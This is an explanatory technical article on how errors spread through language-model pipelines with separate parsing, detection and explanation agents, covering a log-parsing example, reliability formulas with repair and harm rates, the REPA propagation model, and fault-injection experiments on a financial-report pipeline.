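# Error propagation and inspectability in language-model pipelines with separate parsing, detection and explanation agents

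## How a pipeline of parsing, detection and explanation agents works

A language-model pipeline is software that divides a task into steps and handles each step with one or more separate calls to a large language model (the kind of text-generating program behind ChatGPT). One common division has three roles. A parsing agent turns raw input, such as a server log or a program for a 3D printer, into structured data; a detection agent uses that data to decide whether something is wrong; and an explanation agent explains the decision to the person who has to act on it. People can read and test the written output of each step, which they cannot do with the processing inside a single model. But each step usually works from the previous step's output, not the original input. If the parsing agent misreads the input, the explanation agent can therefore produce a well-written account of a fault that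 never happened, or wrongly reassure the reader that nothing is wrong.

### Terms and notation

An *agent* here is a model call, or a series of calls, with a fixed role. Most of these systems have less independence than the word suggests. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* (2026) describes an agent as a regular language model that acts as a planner, an extractor or a verifier depending on its prompt and the tools it can call. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) similarly uses the word for distinct model roles that run in a predefined sequence. A *stage* is the step that one agent carries out. Earlier stages are *upstream* of it, and later stages are *downstream*. Not every stage needs a language model. *LLM4Log* (2026) observes that many practical designs for log analysis pair a lightweight conventional detector with a language model that makes the result more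 robust or easier to interpret.

A *handoff* is the message that one stage passes to the next. In the toolkit described in OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the term instead means a transfer of control over a conversation, and the new agent receives the entire previous history unless the developer filters it. A handoff in a parsing pipeline contains much less, often just a single table or a list of named fields and values, and later stages have no access to anything it omits.

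A *trace* is the stored record of every stage's inputs, outputs and tool calls in one run. In OpenAI's *Tracing* documentation, each recorded step is a "span", which may hold the text a model received and returned, or a tool's name, arguments and result. A single turn can produce many spans. In the documentation's example, a 97-second turn by a main agent and two helpers produced 11 for model responses and 10 for tool calls.

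Belay, Haghipour and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and LLM-Based Multimodal Anomaly Detection*, write a pipeline as a composition of functions. With three stages it is

y = A₃(A₂(A₁(x)))

where x is the raw input, A₁ the parser, A₂ the detector and A₃ the explainer. In their version y is the anomaly decision; with an explainer at the end, y is the decision together with its explanation. The formula is strict about who receives what. A₃ has only what A₂ passes on, so the second handoff must carry the structured data as well as the verdict if the explanation is to cite any evidence. And no stage after the first has x.

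Some builders relax that last condition by *re-grounding*, or giving a later stage the original input as well as the previous stage's output, so that the pipeline computes A₂(A₁(x), x) instead of A₂(A₁(x)). *LLM-ADAM* (Eslaminia, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a re-grounded system that screens 3D-printer programs for settings likely to spoil the print. Its final agent, the judge, receives both the extracted settings and a shortened copy of the program.

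The simplest alternative to a pipeline is a single call, y = M(x), in which one model M produces the whole output y from the input x at once. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Online Log Analysis Using Large Language Models with Prompt Strategies*, prompted a model to give a label, normal or abnormal, and a reason in the same reply. The input stays in the prompt throughout, but there is no intermediate output for a reader to examine. When researchers run the same task both ways, the one-call version is the *single-call baseline*.

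In a debate, by contrast, several agents receive the same input x and argue over it to identify what *Natural Language Processing* (2026) calls "the most justified solution". If one agent misreads x, the others still have their own readings of it, whereas in a pipeline the next agent receives the misreading in place of x. Some debate systems also divide the work, as a pipeline does. In *PhishDebate* (2025), four agents argue over whether a website is fraudulent, but each concentrates on one aspect of the site: its address, its page code, its wording or its imitation of a brand.

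### One log line through three stages

A log is a record of the short messages that software writes as it works. Logs are long and repetitive, so analysis usually begins with parsing. The parser keeps the fixed words of a message, replaces the changing parts (addresses, counts, file names) with an asterisk, and files the message under the resulting *template*. Drain, a popular rule-based parser, reduces 4,747,964 messages from the Blue Gene/L supercomputer to 376 distinct events, according to *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025).

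A parser sometimes replaces an important word with an asterisk. Le and Zhang (2021), in *Log-based Anomaly Detection Without Log Parsing*, found two Blue Gene/L messages that differ only in their last word. "Machine check enable" reports normal behavior, while "machine check interrupt" reports a fault. The parser Drain treated the last word as a variable and assigned both messages to the template "machine check *", which covered 6,594 messages. It should have produced two templates, each with its last word intact.

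Suppose a detection agent receives only the template, and its prompt includes examples that label "machine check *" as normal. Le and Zhang recorded the parsing error in the table; the verdict and the explanation are hypothetical.

| Stage | Receives | Produces | What a reader of the output finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | machine check interrupt | machine check * | A well-formed template, with an asterisk where templates usually have one |
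| Detection | machine check * | machine check *; normal | A verdict that agrees with the labelled examples |
| Explanation | machine check *; normal | "Routine machine-check message, consistent with normal operation. No action needed." | A clear account that agrees with the verdict and the template |

Nothing in the last column suggests a problem. The detector made a reasonable decision about the text it received, and the explainer described that decision accurately. A reader can find the loss only by comparing the raw line with the template, which means going back two handoffs from the explanation. This is *error propagation*, in which a mistake in one stage changes the output of later ones. It is also a *silent error*, one that no later stage, check or person flags.

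A better detector would not help, because the parser gives it the same input for both messages. If x₁ is the normal message and x₂ is the fault, then A₁(x₁) = A₁(x₂), so A₂(A₁(x₁)) = A₂(A₁(x₂)) for any detector A₂. (Language models often choose their words partly at random, so two runs may differ, but the probability of each verdict is the same for both messages.) If a share p of the messages under a template are faults, a detector that calls them all normal is wrong on p of them, and one that calls them all faults is wrong on 1 − p. No rule that uses only the template can be expected to beat the smaller of these two error rates. Changing the verdict from normal to fault replaces missed faults with false alarms, and the explainer can write an equally fluent paragraph for either verdict. *Impact of Log Parsing on Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection* (2023), crediting earlier work by Shin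 and colleagues, states the general condition that parsing must preserve *distinguishability*, meaning that normal and abnormal logs that differed before parsing must still differ afterwards.

Losing such a word in parsing does not always hide the fault from the detector. Many detectors read a sequence of messages, and the messages around a fault may reveal it even when its own template does not. Some parsers also keep the removed values in a separate column beside the template, so "interrupt" may survive there, but it reaches the detector only if the pipeline passes it on. A language model used as the parser would cause the same loss as a rule-based one if it returned the same template. Peng, Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion*, point out that language-model detectors that work from stored templates inherit the ambiguity,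 and their own system reads the raw log text instead. How much such errors reduce accuracy depends on the parser and the detector.

### Visible, checkable, checked, correct

Builders often call a pipeline's intermediate outputs "transparent" or "auditable". Those words don't distinguish between four separate properties, and "machine check *" shows that an output can have some of them without the others.

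The template is *visible* once the trace stores it and someone can open the trace. It is *checkable* only if there is a raw line or a list of correct templates to compare it with, or a person who knows that the meaning depends on the last word. If the system deletes raw logs after parsing, the template stays visible but nobody can check it against the raw line. The template is *checked* when a person or program has made the comparison, and *correct* when it preserves the information needed for the task, whether or not anyone has checked it.

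None of the first three properties guarantees the fourth. A *gate*, a check at a handoff before the next stage uses the message, might confirm that the template is non-empty and in the right format, so "Machine check *" would pass. The log would then record a successful check, which a later reader could easily take as evidence about the content. *Inspectability*, the degree to which a person or program can read and test what each stage received and produced, depends on the first two properties. Reliability depends on the fourth, and checking improves it only when the check compares the right things and the pipeline acts on the result.

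Research on traces supports keeping the terms separate. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies of the records that agents leave. It concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence and that a uniform structure does not guarantee a uniform meaning. It also found that logging tools widely capture individual model and tool calls, but capture interactions between agents less consistently. The handoff is one of these interactions, and it is where the loss of "interrupt" would show.

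Even a careful evaluation checks only some of the results it could check. In their printer study of 200 programs, Eslaminia and colleagues compared extracted settings with hand-recorded values for 20 programs and scored all 200 by their final labels. This is a sensible way to save effort, and more thorough than the evaluation of most systems, but a correct final label does not establish that every setting behind it was correct.

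### Why builders split the work

The reasons that builders give for separate stages are claims about how the systems behave, and each is open to test.

Eslaminia and colleagues argue that a narrow interface is easier to test than one long answer. Their first agent fills in a fixed list of printer settings and their second extracts recommended ranges from the manuals, so each output has a definite form. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* likewise advises making each agent's job narrow enough for someone to validate its output independently. This advice is sound but limited, because an output can have the correct format and still contain a wrong number.

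Splitting the work is also meant to make the hardest job easier. In the printer system, ordinary code compares each setting with its recommended range and records any deviation in a table, so the judge doesn't have to do arithmetic. But the table can be wrong if the first agent misreads a setting. For example, if the recommended nozzle temperature were 200 to 220 degrees and the program set 240, but the first agent reported 210, the table would show a deviation of zero. The judge could still catch the mistake because it also receives the program.

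Separate agents also appeal to developers because each can be replaced. Pehlke and Jansen (2025), in *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI*, built a decision-support pipeline with swappable models at every step, and Eslaminia and colleagues tried different models in different roles. Swapping a model is easy in software, but the rest of the pipeline may not perform as before, because a downstream stage may depend on patterns in the old model's output. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) warns of a related mismatch, in which developers evaluate an agent on cleanly parsed logs and then deploy it on noisy ones.

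The claim most relevant to accountability is that separate stages leave an auditable record. The printer system's builders say a user can work out whether an error began in extraction, the reference ranges, the comparison or the judgment. Pehlke and Jansen make a similar claim for their pipeline, where a final agent turns the intermediate results into a readable explanation, but they say the model's internal computations remain opaque. The record shows what passed between stages but not why a model turned one message into another, and the final explanation is itself model output. *LogSemFuse* (2026) cautions that prompting a language model does not by itself ensure that its explanation rests on the evidence behind the anomaly decision. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* describes a summary that nobody can trace to particular log lines as "neat enough to circulate" but unsafe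 to act on.

Vendors of agent software are cautious about splitting a task among agents. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) says that a sequence of agents can improve accuracy by letting each focus on one thing, but that it adds delay, and recommends trying the whole task with a single agent first. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* warns that splitting too early adds prompts, traces and points of approval without necessarily improving the result. One reason for caution, which *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) raises as an objection to its own approach, is that a task split into s calls has s places to fail, even though each call may become more reliable.

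### Kinds of evidence

Formal models show what must follow if stages fail at given rates and in given ways, but they cannot provide the rates. Controlled experiments are closer to real systems, and those that plant a known error can show that it caused the damage downstream. For example, *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) inserts false content after the first stage of a four-agent pipeline and checks the output of every stage. Its agents are a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer rather than parsing, detection and explanation agents, but in both kinds of pipeline, later agents build on an earlier agent's text. A weakness of this method is that planted errors may not resemble the ones models make unprompted. Other experiments hold the task fixed and vary what one stage passes to the next, which isolates the effect of the handoff.

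Stage-by-stage evaluations of working systems study naturally occurring errors and can show where accuracy drops, but a bad parse followed by a bad verdict does not prove that the parse caused the verdict. Two useful measures are the *repair rate*, how often a stage corrects a wrong upstream answer, and the *harm rate*, how often it makes a right one wrong. Both need a stated denominator. For example, if 20 of 100 cases arrive wrong and a stage repairs ten of them, the repair rate is 10% of all cases but 50% of the cases that arrived wrong.

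Tests of explanations check whether an explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it gives the evidence and reasons that produced the decision. Faithfulness cannot be determined from readers' ratings of clarity. Studies of traces measure *failure attribution*, which means working out from the record which agent and step caused a wrong result. Only studies of people at work can establish whether anyone shown the raw line and the template side by side notices the missing word in time to act.

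## Mathematical models of how errors accumulate

The simplest estimate of a pipeline's reliability, the *product rule*, multiplies the reliabilities of its stages, assuming their errors are independent. If a parser, a detector and an explainer are each right 95% of the time, all three are right in 0.95³ ≈ 86% of cases. For N stages that are each right with probability p, the figure is p^N. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that at 99% reliability per step, the chance of an error-free run falls below one half at 69 steps.

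### Where the product rule goes wrong

The rule assumes that stages err independently, that each stage is as accurate inside the pipeline as it was when tested alone, and that any error spoils the final result. None of these assumptions holds in general, and their failures don't all bias the estimate in the same direction.

Stages that use the same language model tend to go wrong on the same cases, so their errors are not independent. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a model observed the same teammate, and for Claude models all three were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Mixing models only partly solves this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models also make correlated errors, especially when the models are accurate or share a developer or a base architecture.

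With only three stages, shared errors have a limited effect on overall accuracy. If each stage is right on 95% of the same set of cases, the share on which all three are right must lie between 85%, if their errors never overlap, and 95%, if they always do. The product rule gives 86%, near the bottom of that range, so it is slightly pessimistic when stages share errors. Shared errors do more damage when one agent is supposed to check another. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) shows that adding critics of the same family cannot push the error rate below αc, where α is the share of claims that are false and c is the share of those false claims for which the family has no signal. For example, if 10% of verdicts are wrong and every copy of the checking model misses the same 30% of those, 3% of all verdicts stay wrong however many copies check them.

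The assumption of constant accuracy is more dangerous, because it usually makes the estimate too high. A detector's score on correct templates does not measure its accuracy on incorrect ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts by assuming constant accuracy per step, then finds that real models' accuracy does not stay constant over long tasks. Wang, Wen and colleagues collect evidence that errors make further errors more likely. In one study they cite, GPT-4's code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Failed edits may be more common on harder code, and Wang, Wen and colleagues caution that most of the evidence they collect is observational.

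The product rule gives the exact share of runs in which every stage is right, even if errors aren't independent, provided that each stage's accuracy is measured only on cases where all earlier stages were right. But a run can contain an error and still produce the right final result. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested agents on chains of dependent tasks that use software interfaces. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the tasks when they were given individually, so the product rule predicts that it would pass about 35% of 20-task chains. It passed 72.7%. Part of the gap arises because the grading checks only the final task and the earlier results that matter for it. Similarly, a misread timestamp in a log pipeline does the user no harm if the verdict doesn't depend on the time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, concludes that independent compounding is "a useful null model, not an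 empirically confirmed law".

The rule is also sensitive to errors in its inputs. If each stage is right 90% of the time instead of 95%, the result for three stages falls from 86% to 73%. Errors also grow when a system multiplies the confidence its agents report. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) multiplied reported confidence across chains of four independent questions. The calibration error (the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) was 0.16 to 0.20 for single steps and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains.

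Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, keep the product form but add two sources of loss it omits. They measure each step's unreliability as −log(1 − ε), where ε is its chance of failing, so that losses along a chain add up. Each handoff adds a further loss because a summary omits things the next agent needs. At 0.02 per handoff, a value they assume for illustration, the two handoffs in a three-stage pipeline would lower its reliability from 86% to about 82%. The second loss occurs when a single agent does all the work, since its accuracy may drop as its prompt fills with earlier steps. Splitting a task improves reliability when it avoids more of this second loss than the handoffs add. If accuracy does not depend on prompt length, handoffs only reduce reliability.

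They tested the model on reconciling a ledger, one transaction per step. They measured a single agent and individual handoffs, and used the results to predict that a chain of agents handling five transactions each would begin to outperform a single agent at 10 transactions. The chain did better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. They ran no ledger shorter than 20 transactions, so the predicted crossover at 10 remains untested. Their agents also all did the same job, whereas a parser and an explainer do different ones.

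### Adding repair and harm

The product rule leaves no room for a later stage to repair an earlier mistake. Let a be the share of cases that arrive right at a stage, r its repair rate among the wrong arrivals and h its harm rate among the right ones. The share that leaves the stage right is

a′ = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r

The first term counts right answers that survive and the second counts wrong ones that the stage repairs. Setting r to zero recovers the product rule.

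Suppose that a = 0.90, r = 0.10 and h = 0.02. These values are an illustration, not a measurement. The next stage gives 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.892, or 89.2%, and another stage with the same rates gives 88.5%. A stage that spoils only one right answer in 50 and repairs one wrong answer in ten has made the output worse. If such stages continue, accuracy approaches the value at which repairs and harms cancel out, r/(r + h) = 0.10/0.12 = 83%. After n stages the distance from that limit is (1 − r − h)ⁿ = 0.88ⁿ times the original distance, so the limit is the same for every starting point:

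| Accuracy at the start | After 1 stage | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.2% | 88.5% | 86.9% | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| 70% | 71.6% | 73.0% | 76.3% | 79.6% | 83.3% |

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) defined the two rates for models that revise their own answers, with r as the "critique score" and 1 − h as the "confidence level". Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the recursion and its limit in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They estimated the rates from a single round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. Across eight models and eight datasets, the predicted curves closely followed the measured ones. This is good evidence for the formula when one model repeats one job, but weaker evidence for a pipeline, where each stage has a different job and therefore its own r and h.

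Some evidence suggests that rates measured for different operations can be combined to estimate the effect of running them in sequence. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) had one model answer a problem, had it answer again after reading another model's solution, and then had a third model check the result and replace it if necessary. Within each sample, combining the rates for the two operations gave a figure that was close, on average, to the directly measured effect of both.

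Reitich also points out that both measurements must apply the same test of success to the same kind of output. Parsing pipelines do not meet this condition, because a parser is judged on its template and a detector on its verdict. The formula still holds if a is the share of correct parses and a′ the share of correct verdicts, but r then includes verdicts that are right by luck. For example, if 97% of messages are normal and all messages are equally likely to be misparsed, a detector that labels every message normal has an apparent repair rate of 97%, although it has repaired nothing. Repairing a template such as "machine check *" requires information from outside the template, which re-grounding can supply.

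### When an extra stage helps

Subtracting a from a′ gives the change in accuracy, (1 − a)r − ah. An extra stage therefore helps only if

(1 − a)r > ah

or, put differently, if r exceeds h by a factor of more than a/(1 − a). At 90% accuracy the factor is 9. In the illustration above, a harm rate of 2% would require a repair rate above 18%, and the stage had only 10%. Reitich notes that the factor rises from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%, where a stage that spoils more than one right answer in 19 makes things worse even if it repairs every error. So a reviewing agent that was worth having may become a liability after someone improves the parser, although the agent itself has not changed.

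The effect appears in practice when models revise their own answers. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found that Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers to a set of yes/no reading questions and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy still fell from 89.3% to 88.2% because the model started with far more right answers than wrong ones, so it lost 159 right answers and gained only 122. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on the same questions. Barrak (2025) measured both rates for a separate planner, executor and critic, according to the abstract of *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*.

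The condition is an identity, so it always holds for the cases used to measure the rates, but those rates may not apply elsewhere. Reitich gave worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems, written by the model Mistral, to another model, Llama 3.2. Llama's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%, as 114 right answers became wrong and 32 wrong ones became right. When the two models swapped roles, Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The rates are specific to a combination of models, prompts and tasks, so a builder who changes any of these has to measure them again.

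Repair rates may also fall as the upstream stage improves. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer errors but harder ones. Calculation slips, which are easier to fix, accounted for 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but 22% of those of a stronger DeepSeek model. If this is right, a better parser makes a reviewing stage less useful, both by raising the factor that r must exceed and by lowering r.

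A stage must notice an error before it can fix it, so the repair rate can be split into two parts. In Anchan and Sen's version, a checker detects a share q of the failures and a retry fails with probability e, so r = q(1 − e). They also assume that the checker never spoils a right answer, which makes h zero and means checking cannot reduce accuracy, though it still has a cost. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found less reliable checking and repair in ten agents that carry out tasks on a computer's command line. The agents fixed only about half of the errors they detected and did not approve roughly 10% of their correct solutions.

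More attempts do not make up for a weak repair step. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) told coding agents only that a check had failed and let them try again. One round repaired 30% of the mistakes. If that rate had stayed constant, eight rounds would have repaired 1 − 0.7⁸ = 94%, but they repaired 54% to 59%. The agents repaired the easy mistakes first and failed to repair the rest in any later round.

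A model with only two states, right and wrong, also treats every error as repairable, but a false alarm may be impossible to undo once somebody has acted on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues therefore use three states: clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed. In their illustration, each step contaminates a clean run with probability 0.03 and turns a contaminated run into a failure with probability 0.05. Without recovery, about 10% of runs complete 100 steps without failing irreversibly. If each step also restores a contaminated run with probability 0.25, about 60% do. *The Hallucination Snowball* uses a four-state model.

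### Predicting how far an error spreads

All of these models treat each answer as either right or wrong. But a message between agents can be slightly wrong, or wrong in several ways at once, and an agent may pass on part of an error. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model for such errors called Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA). It measures how each agent reacts to a disturbance and combines these reactions to predict the effect on the final output.

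The measurements come from pairs of runs with the same question, models and workflow, but the researchers insert an error into one run of each pair. Another language model, the *observer*, compares the two runs at every agent's input and output. It scores how much they differ, from 0 to 1, on four scales: factual error, hallucination, faithfulness to the source and relevance to the task. Each comparison produces a list of four scores, x. The run without the inserted error may still be incorrect, so x measures a difference between the runs, which is not necessarily a mistake.

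REPA then fits two tables of weights for each agent. The *input-assembly map* A predicts how much the agent's input will differ, given the differences in the material that flows into it. The *response map* M predicts how much its output will differ as a result:

x(input) = A × (differences in the source and in upstream outputs)

x(output) = M × x(input)

Separating the two shows whether an agent received a badly distorted input or reacted badly to a mildly distorted one. Weights in M are small for an agent that ignores a false statement and large for one that elaborates on it. M can also link the scales, for example when a factual error in the input tends to come with an unfaithful output. The researchers estimate both maps by regression, allowing no negative weights and penalizing large ones.

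To predict the outcome for a new question, REPA starts with the measured difference z at the point where the error enters and works through the agents in order. For three agents in a row the prediction is

ŷ = M₃A₃M₂A₂M₁A₁z

which is read from right to left. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that there is only one scale, that every A is 1 and that the error starts at 0.8. If the parser passes on 0.9 of a difference, the detector 0.5 and the explainer 1.1, the final difference is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.40. This resembles the product rule, but the factors are sizes of reactions and not probabilities. Where a workflow branches, REPA adds up the contributions of all the paths, and it treats each round of a feedback loop as a new agent. A final step, the readout, selects the agent whose output the user sees. Averaging over many questions and dividing by the size of the inserted errors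 gives a score for how susceptible the workflow is.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, using three Qwen models and six workflows arranged as a sequence, parallel voting, debate, a hierarchy, feedback rounds and a mesh. Only the sequence is arranged like a parsing, detection and explanation pipeline, and its agents had other roles. The predicted order of susceptibility agreed well with the measured order, with an average rank correlation of about 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicts the final output directly from the inserted error and ignores the steps between. Information about the individual agents and their connections clearly helps to predict which arrangements are fragile.

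REPA is much less help in predicting how large the damage will be. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on scales from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct regression. The same contrast appears in ErrPropBench-10, Yu and colleagues' benchmark of 1,500 questions in ten settings, including DNA, photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. The rank correlation averaged 0.81, but the average error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. On photosynthesis, REPA's rank correlation was 0.82, but its average error was 0.39. A builder could reasonably use REPA to choose between two designs, but not to guarantee that errors will stay below some level.

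Its scores describe what happens after an error of a given size enters the pipeline. They do not give the probability of failure, which also depends on how often the agents make such errors on their own. A workflow that is very sensitive to bad parses may still be reliable if bad parses are rare.

The observer is another weakness. Yu and colleagues compared its scores with the combined judgments of two other language models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.87 for factual errors but only 0.60 for hallucinations, and it was weaker and less consistent on the other two scales. The predictions also rest on an earlier scoring procedure, in which the observer's input included a description of the inserted error and an instruction not to use it as evidence. If the description influenced the scores anyway, it would make them artificially consistent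 across different points in a run, and the predictions would look more accurate than they are.

Separate tests scored the final answers as correct or incorrect. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent that used the shared input received the false version, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent did. The smaller loss does not show that a strict pipeline can tolerate parsing errors, because although such an error also enters at one place, all the later agents' information comes from there. Re-grounding protects against a parser's mistakes, but it exposes every stage to the raw input, and the larger loss indicates the risk if that input is false.

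REPA can also run in reverse to find where a problem began. It takes the decline in each agent's output and subtracts the part that declines upstream would explain, which leaves the agent's own contribution. It identified the faulty agent in 77% of cases with a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 43% and 23% for a simpler method based only on how much each agent's output changed. But the fault in this test was unusually easy to see. The researchers had disabled one agent so that it returned a notice that no answer was available, and the observer checked whether content was missing, not whether it was true, so an output such as "Machine check *" would have passed. The method also needs a healthy run of the same case for comparison, which an engineer investigating a real failure may not have.

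## Experiments that plant an error and follow it

*Fault injection* is one way to measure the rates that the mathematical models need. An experimenter alters one intermediate output, lets the rest of the pipeline run as usual, and checks the effect on the final output. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes this as a long-standing practice in engineering dependable systems.

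In a language-model system, the altered output may be a message between agents, a model's reply or a tool's result. Software described in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can inject faults at all three points, and it stores matching traces of runs with and without the fault. The run without the fault permits a conclusion about cause, because if a pipeline goes wrong much more often on the same cases when the error is present, the difficulty of the cases cannot explain the increase. Yu and colleagues used the same kind of paired runs to fit REPA.

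### A false figure in a financial report

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Prabhjot Singh and Bhushan Pawar followed false numbers through a pipeline that writes financial reports. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns the results into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer checks the prose for internal consistency. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text. The first three roles roughly correspond to parsing, detection and explanation.

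The pipeline answered 140 questions from FinanceBench, which pairs questions about company filings with known answers. After the researcher finished, a program altered two or three figures per question, 346 in all. It raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

In Singh and Pawar's example, the researcher's text gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from the false figure, the writer attributes rising costs to supply-chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the report as sound. The error thus passes from a raw figure to a derived figure to a narrative, and becomes harder to check. Anyone with the filing could check the raw figure in seconds, but the filing doesn't contain the 8.3%, and the supply-chain explanation includes no figure to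 check.

Singh and Pawar tried to detect the errors in each agent's output in two ways. They used gpt-4o as a judge to look for suspicious claims, without giving it the filings. They also used an ordinary program to compare the numbers in the text with reference values, allowing a difference of up to 1%.

| Output examined | gpt-4o judge | Comparison with reference | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
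| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

More than half of the judge's decline came at the first handoff, where the analyst turned figures into calculations. The reviewer changed little because its job was only to edit the text.

The percentages are shares of all 346 errors, including any that an agent had already dropped from the text, so detection can fall because an error has become harder to recognize or because it is gone. In a later experiment without checks, about 39% of the planted errors no longer appeared in the final report. That experiment used a different model, so its figure can't simply be subtracted from these, but some of the 82 errors that Singh and Pawar describe as surviving undetected may not have survived. They also give no false-alarm rate for the judge. A judge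 that flags many correct figures will also catch more false ones, but it would be of little use in practice.

Four other models replaced the judge, but only for the researcher's output. Their detection rates ranged from 51.4% for Llama-3-70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. The models caught 71% to 98% of the altered percentages but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts, because a large change in a percentage often looks absurd, while $71.2 billion is a believable cost for Boeing. Singh and Pawar call this a structural ceiling. Newer models may be better at spotting inconsistencies, but if a false figure is plausible and nothing else in the text conflicts with it, no model can detect it without checking the source. Singh and Pawar also project that the best of these models would detect just 60% to 65% of the errors in the final report, but this claim is weaker because they never tested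 that model on the final report.

### Gates at the handoffs and a check at the end

For their main experiment, Singh and Pawar ran three versions of the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first had no checks. The second had an end check, a program that compared the numbers in the finished report with a reference. The third had the same kind of program at each of the three handoffs, where it marked wrong values and gave the next agent the figures to use instead.

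| | No check | End check | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors surviving in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports counted as free of errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates clearly worked, but the experiment does not show that their earlier placement was the reason. Singh and Pawar conclude that when a pipeline verifies matters more than whether it does, because they say only the placement of the check varied. However, the gates also differed from the end check in that there were three of them and they supplied corrections. The end check examined a finished text and could not change it, so it could not have lowered survival. The 2.3-point difference from the unchecked pipeline is presumably variation between runs.

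A fair test of placement would let the end check replace wrong figures or return the report to the writer. Such a check might have removed many errors, since comparison with reference values still detected 67.1% of them in the reviewer's output in the first experiment. It would have been less effective against consequences such as the 8.3% increase, so checking early may well be better, though the size of any advantage has not been measured.

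The gates also had a list of correct values, which many deployed systems lack. In the first experiment, the reference included the researcher's output from before the errors were planted. A company that already had such a list would have little need for a researcher agent. The result applies best to handoffs where the source itself can serve as the reference. For example, a gate after a log parser can compare each template with the raw line. The detector's verdict has no comparable reference, because it is what the pipeline is supposed to find out.

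Catching an error did not always correct it. The gates caught 266 of the 346 errors, and only one of those interventions rejected a correct value. In 87 of the 266 cases (32.7%), the wrong figure disappeared but the next agent failed to carry the right one forward, which left a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value directly into the next agent's context instead of relying on the agent to follow a note.

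They blame these gaps for the lower quality score of the gated reports, 3.93 against 4.44 with the end check. The scores are too noisy to support this explanation, though it is plausible. The unchecked reports and those with an end check came from the same procedure, yet their scores differ by 0.28, while the gated reports score only 0.23 below the unchecked ones. The evaluator also judged internal consistency without seeing the correct figures, so a coherent report about a false number could earn full marks.

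### Why the escape rates do not multiply

Singh and Pawar model the spread of an error as a *Markov process*, in which the next state depends only on the present one. An error begins as a raw fact, becomes a derived figure, then becomes part of a narrative, and finally becomes invisible. Its probability of escaping at each handoff is the share of errors that the gate there missed, which was 24.6% at the first, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. Multiplying the three gives a predicted survival rate of 10.6%, compared with a measured rate of 16.2%.

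The multiplication is not valid because each gate's rate is a share of all 346 errors, rather than of the errors that had escaped the earlier gates. The first gate caught about 261 errors (75.4%) and all three together caught 266 (76.9%), so the second and third gates caught about five of the roughly 85 errors that passed the first. The product implies that 37 errors should have evaded all three gates, but 80 did.

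Singh and Pawar attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to rounding, unit conversion and changes of format, such as "71200" for "$71.2 billion". Ordinary code can have shared blind spots too, because if a program cannot match a number because of its format, a second copy will usually fail on it as well. Only 56 errors reached the final report, so at least 24 of the 80 that no gate caught disappeared for other reasons, which the model also omits.

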